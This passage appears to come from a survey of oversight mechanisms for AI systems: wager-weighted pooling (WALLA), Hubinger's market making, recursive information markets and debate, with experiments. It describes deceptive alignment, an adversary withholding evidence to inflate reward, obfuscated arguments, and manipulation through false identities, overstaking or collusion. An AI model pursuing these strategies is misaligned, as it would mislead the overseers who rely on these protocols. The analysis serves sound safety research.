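The pooled forecast is (0.11 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.2)/0.15 = 0.71, while equal weights would give 0.53. If the figure proves correct, model 1 scores 0.99 and model 2 scores 0.36. Model 3 staked nothing, so model 1's baseline is model 2's score, and model 1 receives 0.11 × (0.99 − 0.36 − 0.055) = 0.063. If model 1 had doubled its wager to 0.22, its expected payout beforehand would have been zero.

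The payouts no longer cancel. In this example the operator pays out 0.037 if the answer is yes and keeps 0.061 if it is no. Luo and colleagues prove that when scores run from 0 to 1, the operator cannot lose more than 1/(4*c*) on a question, which is 0.5 here, however many agents take part. Doubling *c* halves every wager and every payout but leaves the weights unchanged. The operator can therefore make the subsidy as small as it likes, but this also shrinks the agents' reward for taking care. Agents may need some subsidy to bet against well-informed rivals. Hanson's market maker provides one, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* suggests one for wagers.

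### Two ways to set the baseline

The guarantees of honesty and proportional wagers hold for any baseline that leaves out the agent's own report and wager. Luo and colleagues try two such baselines: WALLA I uses the wager-weighted average of the other agents' scores, and WALLA II uses the score of their average forecast.

Suppose two agents with equal wagers report 0.2 and 0.8. Whatever the outcome, one scores 0.96 and the other 0.36, an average of 0.66. A third agent that reports 0.5 scores 0.75 either way, so under WALLA I it can make a guaranteed profit, known as arbitrage, on any small wager while knowing nothing about the question. Under WALLA II the baseline is the score for a report of 0.5, which is also 0.75, so the profit disappears. Chen and colleagues, who found the same flaw in weighted-score wagering, note that an agent can't plan to exploit it in a single round because it doesn't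 know what the others will report. Over thousands of similar questions, it could probably guess their reports.

To achieve this, WALLA II gives up normality, the property that an agent never expects to gain when a rival's forecast moves closer to what the agent believes is correct. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three agents with equal wagers report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The middle agent earns nothing because the baseline forecast it faces is 0.4, the same as its own. If the first agent moves from 0.1 to 0.4, the other two agents' errors, as the middle agent sees them, no longer cancel. The baseline rises to 0.55, and the middle agent now expects a profit. An agent in that position has a reason to correct one rival and leave the other mistaken, whereas under WALLA I it gains most if both stay wrong.

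### Learning what to wager

The theorem on wagers concerns the advantage that an agent expects, which can be wrong. An agent that treats its own estimate as the truth always expects to beat a rival that it knows has reported something else, by the square of the difference between their reports. Its wagers would then measure how much it disagrees with its rivals rather than how much it knows. Wagers are useful as weights only if they are based on experience of when a model does better than the others.

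Luo and colleagues therefore trained small networks to set the wagers. They used four small open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Aloe (a medical version of Llama 3) and BioMistral (trained on biomedical text). They left the models unchanged and gave each one an extra network that turns the model's hidden state, its internal representation of the question, into a wager. Each network learns only from its own model's payouts. In the example above, model 1 received 0.575 per unit wagered. Adding back the charge of 0.055 gives 0.63, which is the model's actual advantage and, in hindsight, its best wager. This calculation doesn't require any other model's answer.

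The experimenters compared WALLA with equal weighting and with centrally trained methods. In stacked generalisation, one central network learns how to weight the models from all their hidden states. A router is a central network that learns which model to trust from the question and, in some versions, the models' private material. The table gives accuracy in per cent for WALLA I and for RouteLLM, one of three routers tested. PubMedQA asks yes/no questions about biomedical research, and the experimenters could show the relevant abstract to only one model. The other datasets are multiple-choice. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, MMLU covers 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge covers school science. The wager networks for ARC-Challenge had trained only on MMLU.

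| Test | Equal weights | WALLA I | RouteLLM | Stacked generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, four copies of Aloe, one with the abstract | 71.7 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| PubMedQA, four different models, one with the abstract | 76.5 | 82.1 | 79.1 | 84.8 |
| The same, with an irrelevant abstract for another model | 74.6 | 81.2 | 77.9 | 84.4 |
| MedMCQA, four different models | 76.5 | 81.2 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
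| MMLU, four different models | 85.2 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, four different models | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.6 | 90.4 |

WALLA beat equal weighting every time and always scored below stacked generalisation, by about three points at most. Luo and colleagues describe this as matching the centralised methods, which is roughly fair on accuracy. But Gemma 2 alone scored 87.2% on MMLU and 90.4% on ARC-Challenge, so a manager who picked the best model would have done slightly better than WALLA on both.

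The pooled probabilities fell further behind. BayesX, the team's synthetic forecasting dataset, starts from a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 and gives one model evidence that usually moves the correct answer towards 0.5. The informed model is therefore the least confident, and weighting models by their confidence did worse than equal weighting. WALLA's networks always gave the informed model the largest wager, but the pooled forecast was still off by about 9 percentage points with four models, 16 with eight and 24 with twelve. The error of stacked generalisation rose only from 6 to 8. WALLA's error probably grew because the other models' small wagers never quite reach zero and add up as the group grows. On PubMedQA, too, accuracy held up with more models but the pooled probabilities got worse.

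When Luo and colleagues first calibrated each model, adjusting its probabilities to match how often it was right, WALLA's accuracy on the PubMedQA test with an irrelevant abstract rose from 81.2% to 87.2%, above stacked generalisation. They don't report results for stacked generalisation with the calibrated models, so WALLA's lead may come from the calibration rather than the wagers.

The payouts raise doubts about whether independent companies would take part. An agent that wagers optimally should never expect to lose, yet on MMLU all four models lost money on average, although for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 the loss was within the margin of error. On MedMCQA, Gemma 2 and BioMistral lost while the other two gained. The networks kept wagering because their training gave them no option to leave. A company that kept losing money would withdraw its model, and the experiment doesn't show how well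 the pool would perform without it.

### Influence, outcomes and actions

The experiments also don't test the honesty guarantee, because the models' predictions were fixed and no model could have lied to raise its payout. They do show that separately trained wagers can come close to weights learned with access to every model's internals. As with prediction markets, the case for WALLA is therefore strongest when the agents belong to different firms, which won't share their models' internals or their private data.

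Such firms may care about more than the payout. An agent that stakes *d* more than its best wager gives up only *cd*² in expected payout. To push for rejection of the revenue figure, model 2 in the example could raise its wager from 0.04 to 0.15, which would reduce its expected payout by 0.006 and pull the pooled forecast from 0.71 to 0.50. Luo and colleagues class WALLA as resistant to manipulation, but their proof, like the Brier score's guarantee, does not cover interests beyond the payout.

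Weighted-score wagering protects against agents entering under false names, but WALLA appears not to. Suppose the rest of the pool has staked 1 in total under WALLA I and an agent expects an advantage of 0.1. Under one name it should wager 0.1, for an expected payout of 0.005. If it instead wagers 0.05 under each of two names, its expected payout is 0.007, because the charge rises with the square of each wager. Luo and colleagues don't list resistance to false names as a goal, and their proofs assume that each agent separately maximises its own payout. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) shows that honest reporting under weighted-score wagering stops being optimal once players can cooperate. WALLA has a similar weakness, since one agent's report helps to set its partners' baselines.

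Training the wagers takes many questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues used four fifths of each main dataset, or about 30,000 questions from PubMedQA and 146,000 from MedMCQA. The ARC-Challenge result suggests that a trained network can set weights for questions that nobody has answered. However, the operator still needs an outcome to compute the payouts or the Brier score.

WALLA also needs a fixed list of possible answers. It could weigh five models' estimates of whether the revenue figure is right, and its payouts would show which models had been wrong. It cannot judge whether Agent B should have downloaded a particular file, or stop Agent D before it runs harmful code. Luo and colleagues leave multi-step reasoning tasks to future work.

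## Market making between a predictor and an adversary

Prediction markets and wagers cannot pay out until someone establishes the outcome. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed a market that settles on a judge's final belief, so nobody has to establish the outcome. One model, the predictor, forecasts the probability the judge will assign to a claim after hearing the arguments about it. A second model, the adversary, offers the argument that will move that forecast furthest. The two take turns until no argument changes the forecast. After training, the operator discards the adversary and keeps the predictor, which should forecast the judge's final view straight away. The judge only has to read arguments for the training questions.

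The predictor acts as the market maker, and its forecast serves as the price. Suppose a contract that pays according to the judge's final belief in the revenue figure costs £0.70, and the opposite contract costs £0.30. A trader that can persuade the judge to lower its belief to 0.05 buys the opposite contract, which will be worth £0.95, and gains £0.65. The further a trader can move the judge from the current price, the more it earns, so a stable price suggests that no remaining argument would move the judge. Traders in Hubinger's market are supposed to influence the outcome, though an ordinary prediction market breaks down if they can.

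### Three rounds on one question

In training, the predictor's penalty grows with the gap between each of its forecasts and the judge's final belief. The adversary's reward is how far its argument moves the predictor's forecast.

Suppose a manager is judging the revenue figure that Agent C misread. The report looks normal, so the predictor first forecasts that she will give the figure a 0.70 chance of being right.

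| Round | Forecast before | Adversary's argument | Forecast after | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | The figure is a thousand times last year's. | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.15 | Last year's report used billions and this one uses millions, so only the units have changed. | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Both reports use millions. | 0.05 | 0.70 |

No further argument moves the forecast, so the exchange ends. The manager reads all three arguments and puts the probability at 0.05. If the penalty is the squared difference, as in the Brier score, the predictor loses 0.42 for its first forecast, 0.01 for its second, 0.49 for its third and nothing for its last.

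The second argument is false, yet the adversary earned 0.60 from it, because its reward depends only on the predictor's next forecast. The predictor lost reward because it expected the manager to remain persuaded. With training, it should learn that the manager will eventually hear the rebuttal and keep its forecast near 0.05 throughout, so the adversary would earn nothing from a lie that a later argument will expose. To make exposure more likely, Hubinger suggests storing with each argument a copy of the adversary that produced it. The adversary in the next round could question that copy or inspect its internals for signs that it knew the claim was false.

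A probability alone is of limited use to a manager who wants to know what went wrong, so Hubinger describes a second version in which the predictor forecasts the judge's whole written answer. Since the adversary can argue for any answer, the judge should eventually hear every position that might convince her, whereas in a debate she hears only the two positions the debaters defend.

### Looking one step ahead

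The adversary in the example earned 1.85 over three rounds. Suppose it also had a page of the filing that would have moved the forecast from 0.70 to 0.05. Showing that page at once would have earned only 0.65 and ended the exchange. An adversary that maximised its total reward would withhold the page and keep moving the forecast up and down for as long as it could. One that maximised only its reward for the current step would show the page immediately, because no other single argument moves the forecast as far. Hubinger calls this second kind myopic, and his proposal depends on it. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever its information changes the buyer's mind, and Paul Christiano concluded that her scheme was untenable because the liar would sell the truth in tiny pieces.

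Hubinger counts the need for myopia as an advantage. His main fear is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that people will deploy it, and then pursues other aims. A model that cares only about its current step has no reason to do this. Debaters also must not plan past the end of the debate, but they have to plan several moves ahead within it, so an inspector would have to work out where their planning stops. With market making, the inspector only has to find out whether the model plans beyond its current step, which Hubinger expects to be easier.

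The predictor needs checking too, since it is the model the operator will use. Forecasting can be harmful because a forecast can make itself come true. For example, a judge who learns that the predictor expects her to reject the figure may reject it for that reason. Hubinger suggests penalising both models during training for any sign of planning ahead, which the judge would look for with the predictor's help. This requires inspection tools that can detect planning inside a model. In the comments, he guessed that simply scaling up the methods of 2020 would produce a deceptive model.

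### The claim about computational power

One commenter argued that market making gives the judge less help than debate. Suppose the judge must find the sum of 1,000 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate she needs to follow only the part of the sum that the two sides dispute, which takes about ten steps. In market making she has to reach the answer herself from the arguments she has seen, which takes about 1,000 steps.

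Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own forecasts. The adversary might point out that the predictor gives *x* for the first half of the list and *y* for the second, and that *x* + *y* = *z*. The judge checks only the addition. If the predictor is right about single numbers, it has to be right about pairs, because otherwise the adversary could gain by showing the correct sum. The same reasoning covers groups of four, and so on up to the whole list.

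Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) extends this argument to R, the class of all yes/no problems that some computer program can settle in a finite time, however long. The judge accepts only arguments of the form "one step of the program leads from this state to that one, and the predictor's output for that state is yes". She can check a single step. The predictor has to be right about the program's last step, so it also has to be right about the step before it, and so on back to the start.

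The result needs strong assumptions. The judge can solve any problem that takes time growing no faster than some power of its size, and she can consult the predictor during training. Arguments may contain pointers, which are references to texts too long for her to read. The models have unlimited computing power, and training makes the predictor perfect. If arguments cannot contain pointers, Hubinger proves the result only for the smaller class EXP, the problems that a program can solve in time that grows exponentially with their size. He soon showed in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) that a rival method, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult that same model, also reaches EXP.

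Even under these assumptions, the judge could not verify the answers and would have to trust them because she knew the predictor was perfect. A real predictor won't be perfect. Adding up 100 numbers this way takes 199 forecasts, one for each number and one for each of the 99 sums, including the total. If each forecast were right 99% of the time, and errors were independent, all 199 would be right only about 14% of the time. During training the judge would then often reward wrong totals. Another commenter pointed out that no physical machine could be perfect on problems this hard, so a safety argument about perfect models doesn't carry over to real ones. Hubinger largely agreed and said the method needs guarantees that hold for imperfect models. He suggested reading the proofs as something like analogies.

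### Objections to the proposal

The predictor learns what will convince the judge, and false arguments can be convincing. In one commenter's example, the adversary says it picked two of 100 numbers at random and got 20 and 30, so the total should be about 2,500. In fact it chose two of the largest, and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger replies that a later adversary would be rewarded for exposing the trick. This works if a convincing rebuttal exists and fits into the exchange, but he accepts that for some questions a false argument may beat every true one.

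A forecast can also settle because the adversary has found a message that persuades the judge to accept its claim and ignore the rest of the exchange. Later arguments then won't change her mind, so the predictor's forecast will be stable but worthless. The commenter who raised this problem noted that debate has it too.

Letting the adversary cite the predictor as evidence allows circular arguments. The predictor might justify 8 − 5 = 2 by citing 2 + 5 = 8, and justify 2 + 5 = 8 by citing 8 − 5 = 2. Both equations are false, but a judge who can check only the step from one to the other would find no error. Sums avoid the problem because each argument relies on shorter sums, down to a single number, which needs no further argument. For a question such as whether a company's accounts are reliable, it is much less clear what the simpler cases would be. If the accounts look sound because the auditor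 approved them, and the auditor looks competent because its clients' accounts are sound, neither claim is simpler. In a debate, the opponent could at least point out a circular argument this short.

Hubinger and his critic argued longest over an objection about the adversary's effect on the predictor's training. Suppose 70 of 100 tossed coins landed heads. Both models have access to all the results, but the judge sees only the coins the adversary reveals, one per argument, and assumes that half of the rest are heads. After ten arguments that reveal seven heads, she estimates 7 + 45 = 52 instead of the correct 70. If the adversary always revealed the same coins, the predictor would forecast 52 from the start and the adversary would get no reward. If the adversary instead decides at random which coins to reveal, and whether to reveal any, the predictor can't reliably forecast the judge's estimate,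 and the adversary's reward is about half a head for each coin. Training might therefore teach the adversary to be unpredictable, which would prevent the predictor from ever settling on a correct and stable answer.

Hubinger replied that such an adversary is not myopic in his sense. A myopic adversary should treat the predictor as fixed and choose the best argument now, ignoring how its habits shape the predictor's training. When the critic asked how to train a model to do that, Hubinger said that rewarding each step separately removes the incentive to look further ahead but does not guarantee myopia, and that it is unknown whether inspection could provide that guarantee. The critic considered writing a small program to test the coin example, but the discussion ends without a result.

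The discussion also leaves open how the predictor would handle questions that would take the judge far longer to settle than any training question. One commenter gave the example of asking someone in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If every training exchange stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast what the judge thinks at that point, which on a hard question may depend mostly on her existing beliefs. Hubinger would train only on exchanges that ran until the forecast stopped changing, but he could not say what the predictor would do with a question that needed longer.

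### The experiment by Gho and colleagues

Gho and colleagues ran the largest test of market making so far, with sixteen models from three families. Each trial used two copies of one model, one as the market maker and the other as the trader. The market maker answers a question with a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader reads this answer and writes a one-sentence argument meant to shift the probability as far as possible. The market maker then answers again after reading the trader's arguments. The process ends when the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another, or after ten answers.

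Each question in the five test sets has two possible answers, and each set has an answer key. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge. Scruples contains ethical dilemmas from online advice forums. The other two sets are parts of the ETHICS dataset: Commonsense, which tests moral intuitions, and Justice, which tests ideas of fairness. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the final answers were than the first ones.

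| Model | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS Commonsense | ETHICS Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.5 | −3.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −1.5 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
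| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.6 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.2 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 9.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.7 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.7 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.2 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.7 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 1B | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.7 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 2.6 | −1.6 | 1.7 | 9.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −3.5 | 0.4 |
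| Llama 3 70B | 17.0 | 4.3 | 1.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 cases and fell in 22. The Qwen models improved in 33 of their 35 cases, but the GPT and Llama models improved in only 25 of 45. The gain of "up to 10%" in the abstract is the Qwen average on ETHICS Justice. Llama's average gain of 5 points on TruthfulQA comes mostly from the 70B model, as the other three Llama models gained an average of 1 point. The paper gives no margins of error, so changes of about a point may be noise.

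Gho and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models benefit most, because small ones reason too poorly and large ones have less room to improve. The Qwen results roughly fit this, except that the 235B model had the family's largest gain on Scruples. The results for the other families don't fit. GPT-4.1 nano gained more than the larger GPT-4.1 models on every test, and the largest Llama model had by far the biggest gain on TruthfulQA.

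These gains can't be credited to the market, because the only baseline was the model's own first answer. The baseline uses one call to the model, while the market uses at least five (three answers and two arguments) and as many as nineteen at the limit of ten answers. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer, or telling it to reconsider, might improve accuracy as much. Gho and colleagues report no comparison with equal computation. It may be relevant that the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, lost accuracy in eight of their ten cases.

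They also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they give no table of debate results and don't describe how they ran the debates. In their conclusion, they add that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations. In those configurations, debate must have either ended up more accurate than market making or started from a lower baseline.

The experiment also differs from Hubinger's proposal in ways that matter more than the accuracy figures. It has no judge, and the market maker revises its own opinion rather than forecasting someone else's. Both models are prompted rather than trained on Hubinger's objectives. Gho and colleagues use "myopic" for agents that cannot see the past, while Hubinger uses it for an adversary that disregards the future. Their stopping rule would also accept probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 as an equilibrium, although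 the first means no and the other two mean yes.

The experiment tested neither the accountability nor the robustness that the abstract claims for the method. The transcript shows which argument came before each change in probability, which could help someone trace an error. But neither copy puts up a deposit or receives a payment, so a bad argument has no consequences for the copy that made it. On robustness, the trader's prompt instructed it not to make anything up, and Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith and did not study deceptive agents. Two copies of one model are also likely to share its mistakes. Even without deception, the trader's task can introduce errors. In one sample prompt, the market maker is certain that washing dishes with dishwashing liquid is morally acceptable, so the trader can shift its probability only by arguing that doing so is wrong. This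 may be why some models became less accurate.

### Recursive information markets

Hubinger's adversary earns its reward by moving a forecast, but an overseer usually has to make a decision, such as whether to publish the financial report, and wants information that improves that decision. A familiar problem with buying information is that the buyer can't tell what a fact is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay for it afterwards. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), by Weiss and colleagues, offers a way round this called the Information Bazaar. The buyer sends a language model to inspect what the sellers offer, and the model brings back only what it buys. In the paper's simulated bazaar, buyer agents request information and can ask follow-up questions, while vendor agents drawing on 725 research papers quote prices.

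Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show that inspection isn't enough, because a seller can still leave out context. Suppose a buyer puts the chance of some event at 0.1. One fact raises this to 0.4, and a second fact, which qualifies the first, lowers it to 0.2. If the buyer values information by how much it expects its logarithmic score to improve, the first fact alone is worth 0.31, but both together are worth only 0.04. The seller therefore earns more by withholding the second fact.

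Their remedy is to let the inspecting model go back to the market for information about the offers. It can ask whether a claim is misleading, send another model to inspect the answers, and repeat this to a fixed depth. It keeps whatever information it buys for every later decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate why keeping this information matters with a buyer choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. The market offers the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and a second round of inspection reveals that boiling removes the toxins. A buyer that remembers the fact about boiling chooses boiled legumes, but one that uses it only to decide which of the first two facts to buy, and then forgets it, can do no better than rice.

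Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who hasn't yet seen the offers can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that bases each decision only on information the buyer has paid for or is entitled to inspect. The theorem assumes that the buyer updates its beliefs perfectly and knows how likely each possible offer is. It also takes the offers as given, so it doesn't show that sellers would become more honest. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for such a market and suggest using it for fact-checking and product reviews, but report no experiments with it.

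For training AI models they propose a different scheme, the marginal value mechanism, which generalises Hubinger's. Copies of one model contribute information in turn, and after each contribution the evaluator notes what it would now decide. Let *d*ₙ be its decision after *n* contributions and *U* the value of a decision. At the end, contribution *n* earns

*R*ₙ = E[*U*(*d*ₙ) − *U*(*d*ₙ₋₁) | everything revealed] − cost of contribution *n*

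Each copy is rewarded for how much the evaluator, in hindsight, thinks it improved the decision. In the earlier example, suppose the decision is which probability to report, its value is given by the Brier score, and nothing is deducted for making arguments. The manager's final probability is 0.05, so the three arguments earn 0.41, −0.48 and 0.49. The false argument, which earned the adversary 0.60 under Hubinger's rule, now loses 0.48 even if the predictor was naive and believed it. The rewards don't sum to zero, so a fixed group of copies could collude to raise their total. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore set no limit on the number of copies, and rely on the chance that a newcomer will profit by exposing the others.

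Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also work out what the copies would do in equilibrium. The first copy considers only information that no later copy could profitably answer, and supplies the piece that looks most valuable to the evaluator on its own. The other copies add nothing. This need not be the information that would help the evaluator most. In their counterexample, the evaluator is about to make the wrong choice, and a fact that costs little to supply would correct it. But a second low-cost fact seems to refute the first, and the third fact, which would settle the matter, costs 100 to supply. The right choice is worth only 1 more than the wrong one, so no copy would gain by defending the first fact, and none offers it. They hope to prove that the evaluator's loss can never exceed the cost of defending the truth. In this case that limit would be 100, which gives no protection because the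 evaluator can lose only 1.

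## Debate before a judge

Market making trains a model to forecast what a judge will eventually believe, whereas in debate the judge decides after hearing two opponents. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to answer or check alone. Two AI systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

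The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. In their example, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear other possible arguments, such as those about beaches or the weather. But if each debater always chooses its strongest reply, this one line of argument is evidence about how all the others would have ended.

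### Narrowing a calculation to one line

Suppose Agent C reports that sales in eight regions add up to £91 million. The true total is £82 million, but Agent C misread region 6's sales as £15 million instead of £6 million. A second agent, the challenger, disputes the total. In each round Agent C must split the disputed figure into two parts, and the challenger picks the part it thinks is wrong.

| Round | Agent C's claim (£ million) | Challenger disputes |
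|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regions 1–4 make 43, regions 5–8 make 48 | Regions 5–8 |
| 2 | Regions 5–6 make 26, regions 7–8 make 22 | Regions 5–6 |
| 3 | Region 5 is 11, region 6 is 15 | Region 6 |

The judge checks three small sums (43 + 48 = 91, 26 + 22 = 48 and 11 + 15 = 26), then opens the filing at region 6. The figure there is 6, which differs from Agent C's, so Agent C loses. Agent C could have put the error somewhere else but could not have hidden it, because if a total is wrong and its two parts add up to it, at least one part must be wrong too. If the total had been right, Agent C could have given true figures throughout and won. Eight lines take three rounds, and about a million take twenty. The same method works for a long computer simulation that involves no randomness, if the claimant states the result at the halfway point and at the end.

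Irving and colleagues prove a general result for debates in which the judge is an algorithm instead of a human. The algorithm's running time and the number of turns may each grow no faster than some power of the question's size. Within these limits, every problem in the class PSPACE has a judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every yes/no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a power of the question's size, however long it takes. A judge who sees only one answer and one supporting argument can handle only the class NP, whose yes answers have proofs that are quick to check. Further turns extend the range of problems by letting the debaters raise and answer more objections.

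Optimal play means both debaters find the best possible statement at every turn, however much computing that takes. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect real models to reach all of PSPACE. In their only experiment, two agents argued about what an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a weak image classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

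The method depends on the pixels being impossible to fake. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody can ever see the coin. Debate therefore reduces the checking to one line, but someone must still check that line. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's workload as the smallest number of bits of the transcript she must inspect to decide correctly, and proves that this number can be small even for complex problems.

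### Flaws that neither debater can find

The challenger in the example won because it knew which region was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with cases where the challenger doesn't know which claim is wrong. Let *x* be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime. To support this, it divides the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain it, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. The challenger has to pick one, probably picks a true one, and loses. This is called an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments arose naturally in debate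 experiments with people.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The estimator is the challenger, but it no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high. If the prover is right about the direction, it gains the size of the error, and otherwise it loses that amount. The error is measured in later rounds by breaking the subclaim down further, and a human judgement settles it in the last round.

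Here the estimator can answer that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is true with probability 0.9. This rejects the whole argument, which needs all ten to be true. If the prover picks a range and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average it gains nothing. The prover also earns a reward if it agrees with the estimator's opening view of the main question, but the estimator's view is that *x* is not prime, so falsely claiming that *x* is prime doesn't earn that reward either.

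The guarantee that the prover will learn to answer correctly has several conditions:

- **The prover knows its subject.** A single strategy available to it must answer both the main question and every subclaim correctly.
- **The argument is stable.** If each subclaim has at most a small probability *e* of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most *ρe*, where *ρ* is a fixed number. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has *ρ* = 4. An argument that fails if any one of its ten steps fails has *ρ* = 10.
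- **The estimator has enough computing power.** It may need more than the prover, and the theorem's limit on how much more rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so each step must have few.
- **Training reaches the right equilibrium.** The prover settles on a strategy that does nearly as well as any other, given that the estimator will respond to it nearly as well as possible.

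If the argument has *d* levels and the first two conditions hold on all but a fraction *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of questions, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5*ε*. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires the conditions to fail on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million. Training may do better than the guarantee, but the proof is little help to an operator who cannot measure such rare failures.

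An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. In the corrected version, from July 2026, an honest estimator can still defeat an unstable false argument, but the protocol also rejects true conclusions supported only by unstable arguments.

### Experiments with human and model judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about a story did not make judges more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) found this with language models as debaters and weaker models as judges. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave the judge the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge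 answer alone. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than exposing bad reasoning.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few of them were likely to know, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group given a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

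The gain is statistically significant, but guessing would score 50%, so part of it may come from a group that started low by bad luck moving back towards chance. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from significant (*p* = 1.0). Among model judges, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance.

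*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines what makes debate succeed or fail. One copy of a strong model, the solver, answers a programming or logic problem. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and argues its case, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The baseline is a judge that hears only the solver's defence. The last column gives the change in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

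| Solver and critic | Judge | Solves alone (strong model, judge) | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the results, since the first pair has a smaller gap than the second. In the two pairs that gained nothing, judges checked the answers far less often once a critic had spoken. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only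 five pairs, but an operator can test both conditions before relying on a critic. In the successful pairs, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, almost entirely because of the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

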